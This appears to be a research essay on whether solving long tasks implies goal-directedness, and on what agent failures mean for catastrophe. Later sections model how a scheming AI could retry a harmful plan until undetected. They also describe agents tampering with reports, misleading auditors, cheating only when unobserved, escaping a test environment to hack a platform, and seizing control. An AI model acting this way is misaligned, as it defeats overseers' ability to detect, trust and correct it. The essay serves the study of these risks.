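In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares observes that long projects run into unforeseen obstacles. To succeed anyway, a system must notice that its plan has failed, find another, and steer back towards the same result. Soares says that a system "wants" an outcome in the behaviourist sense if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This implies nothing about feelings. We wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might begin to describe it as having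 a goal if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

Soares argued that the language models of 2023 seemed to want little for the same reason that they failed at long tasks. He was replying to people who saw the models' apparent lack of wants as evidence against older warnings about AI.

Alex Flint had defined optimization similarly in a 2020 essay, *The Ground of Optimization*. In Flint's definition, an optimizing system tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. A ball in a bowl qualifies because it rolls back to the bottom after a push. Builders who finish a house despite storms and late deliveries also qualify, and they can overcome many more kinds of disturbance than the ball can.

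Such steering matters more on longer tasks. Left uncorrected, random errors with a typical size of 1 per step add up to about 32 after 1,000 steps, like the effect of wind and waves on the ship that never checked its position. Now suppose that the agent removes a tenth of the existing deviation at each step. The variance v then settles at the value where

v = 0.9²v + 1,

which is about 5.3. The typical deviation stays at √5.3, or 2.3, however long the task lasts. Even a weak pull towards the target keeps the work close to it, as long as the pull never stops.

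### Correction from outside the model

The calculation requires a target, but the target can be outside the model, such as a written plan, a set of tests or a supervisor's instructions. In Meyerson and colleagues' million-move run, for example, the method in the prompt and the voting software kept the model on target. This is only a limited counterexample to Soares, because the puzzle contained no surprises.

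Commenters on Soares's post put the objection more generally. A language model might be good at suggesting how to get past the latest obstacle to a result. A program that kept asking it for suggestions and carrying them out could then finish a long task, even if the model itself didn't want the result. Others answered that the combined system would still want the result in Soares's sense. Both points seem right, but it matters for safety where the goal is stored, because a user can change the combined system's goal by editing a line of text but can't so easily change a goal that training has built into the model.

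In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) tested an agent that relied on ordinary code to store and enforce its plan. The agent never abandoned the plan while it was stored this way, but did so at essentially every step when Arjmandi removed the store. This is not very surprising, because the software was then comparing the agent's actions with a plan that it no longer showed to the agent. Only two runs of one game had a score without the store, and the agent never completed a level in any version.

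Outside correction also depends on someone noticing the problem. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that goal drift is hard to catch because it builds up from actions that each look plausible. A manager at the cost-cutting firm might approve each postponed bill separately without noticing that the agent was postponing all of them.

The check can become what the agent pursues. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on the Alignment Forum's copy of the post that Soares overstated the connection between wanting things and solving long tasks. Christiano thought that a system that earns high reward in many situations is especially likely to want reward, or something that usually comes with it. The evidence about cheating fits this view well. If the firm judges its agent only by the monthly report, each correction pushes the agent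 towards a better report. The agent could become very good at overcoming setbacks without ever cutting costs.

Soares's argument is therefore convincing as a claim about whole systems. A system that reliably finishes long, unpredictable tasks must be steering towards something. But the target may be in the software around the model, and it may not be what the user asked for.

### What the failures imply for catastrophe

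An AI that keeps a harmful goal but executes it badly will usually fail, but it may be able to try again. At a 5% error rate per step, for example, one attempt at a 100-step scheme that leaves no room for mistakes succeeds 0.6% of the time. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of m attempts succeeds is

1 − (1−p)^m.

In this example, it reaches 50% after 117 attempts, which many copies of a model could make at the same time.

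Much then depends on whether people notice the failures. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability d of being discovered, and the first discovery puts an end to the scheme. If the AI otherwise keeps trying, its chance of eventual success is

p / (p + d − pd).

| Chance of discovering each failure | Chance that the scheme eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 37% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 1.2% |

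Retrying helps less if every attempt fails for the same reason, but an AI that learned from its failures could do better than these figures. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect, so the danger could grow even if they don't cheat more often.

An agent that loses its goal is more likely to cause an accident. Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Such an AI could kill many people, but it would have no lasting reason to hide what it was doing or resist anyone who stepped in. Reminders, limited permissions and independent safety systems would help. Accidents could still be widespread if thousands of copies lost the same instruction at once, for example because they used the same faulty summariser.

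If the goal is wrong, making the agent more reliable increases the danger. Voting, checking and recovery from errors can help an agent carry out a harmful plan as well as a useful one. Menon and colleagues note that agents currently struggle to hold a goal over long contexts, which limits the risk from deception, and that agents which resist drift may also resist correction.

A wrong goal can have serious effects even if it doesn't involve power. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

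Greenblatt's essay describes how stronger apparent-success-seeking could lead to an AI takeover. If training rewards success over longer and longer periods, models may learn to tamper with the evidence that people will use to judge them. At the cost-cutting firm, the agent might begin by altering the monthly report and later need to mislead the auditors too. A far more capable AI might secure its apparent success most reliably by taking control from anyone who could expose it.

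Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives rough estimates of the danger if developers take no special precautions against hidden misalignment. The risk is roughly equivalent to a 0.25% chance of takeover for AIs that triple the pace of AI research, about 5% for those that speed it up tenfold, and 25% for those just able to do the research without people. The post argues that risk rises because more capable AIs are more likely to deceive their developers undetected, will be given more freedom to act, and will be better at gaining power. It calls the numbers very uncertain.

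A low cheating rate is reassuring only if the agent behaves equally well when it doesn't expect anyone to check. Greenblatt worries that companies may end up choosing models that exploit flaws in their training but behave well in ordinary use. Some of those models might behave well because they had learned to cheat only in training, while others might be hiding a longer-term aim. To tell the difference, testers would need situations in which the agent could gain by cheating and had no reason to suspect a test.
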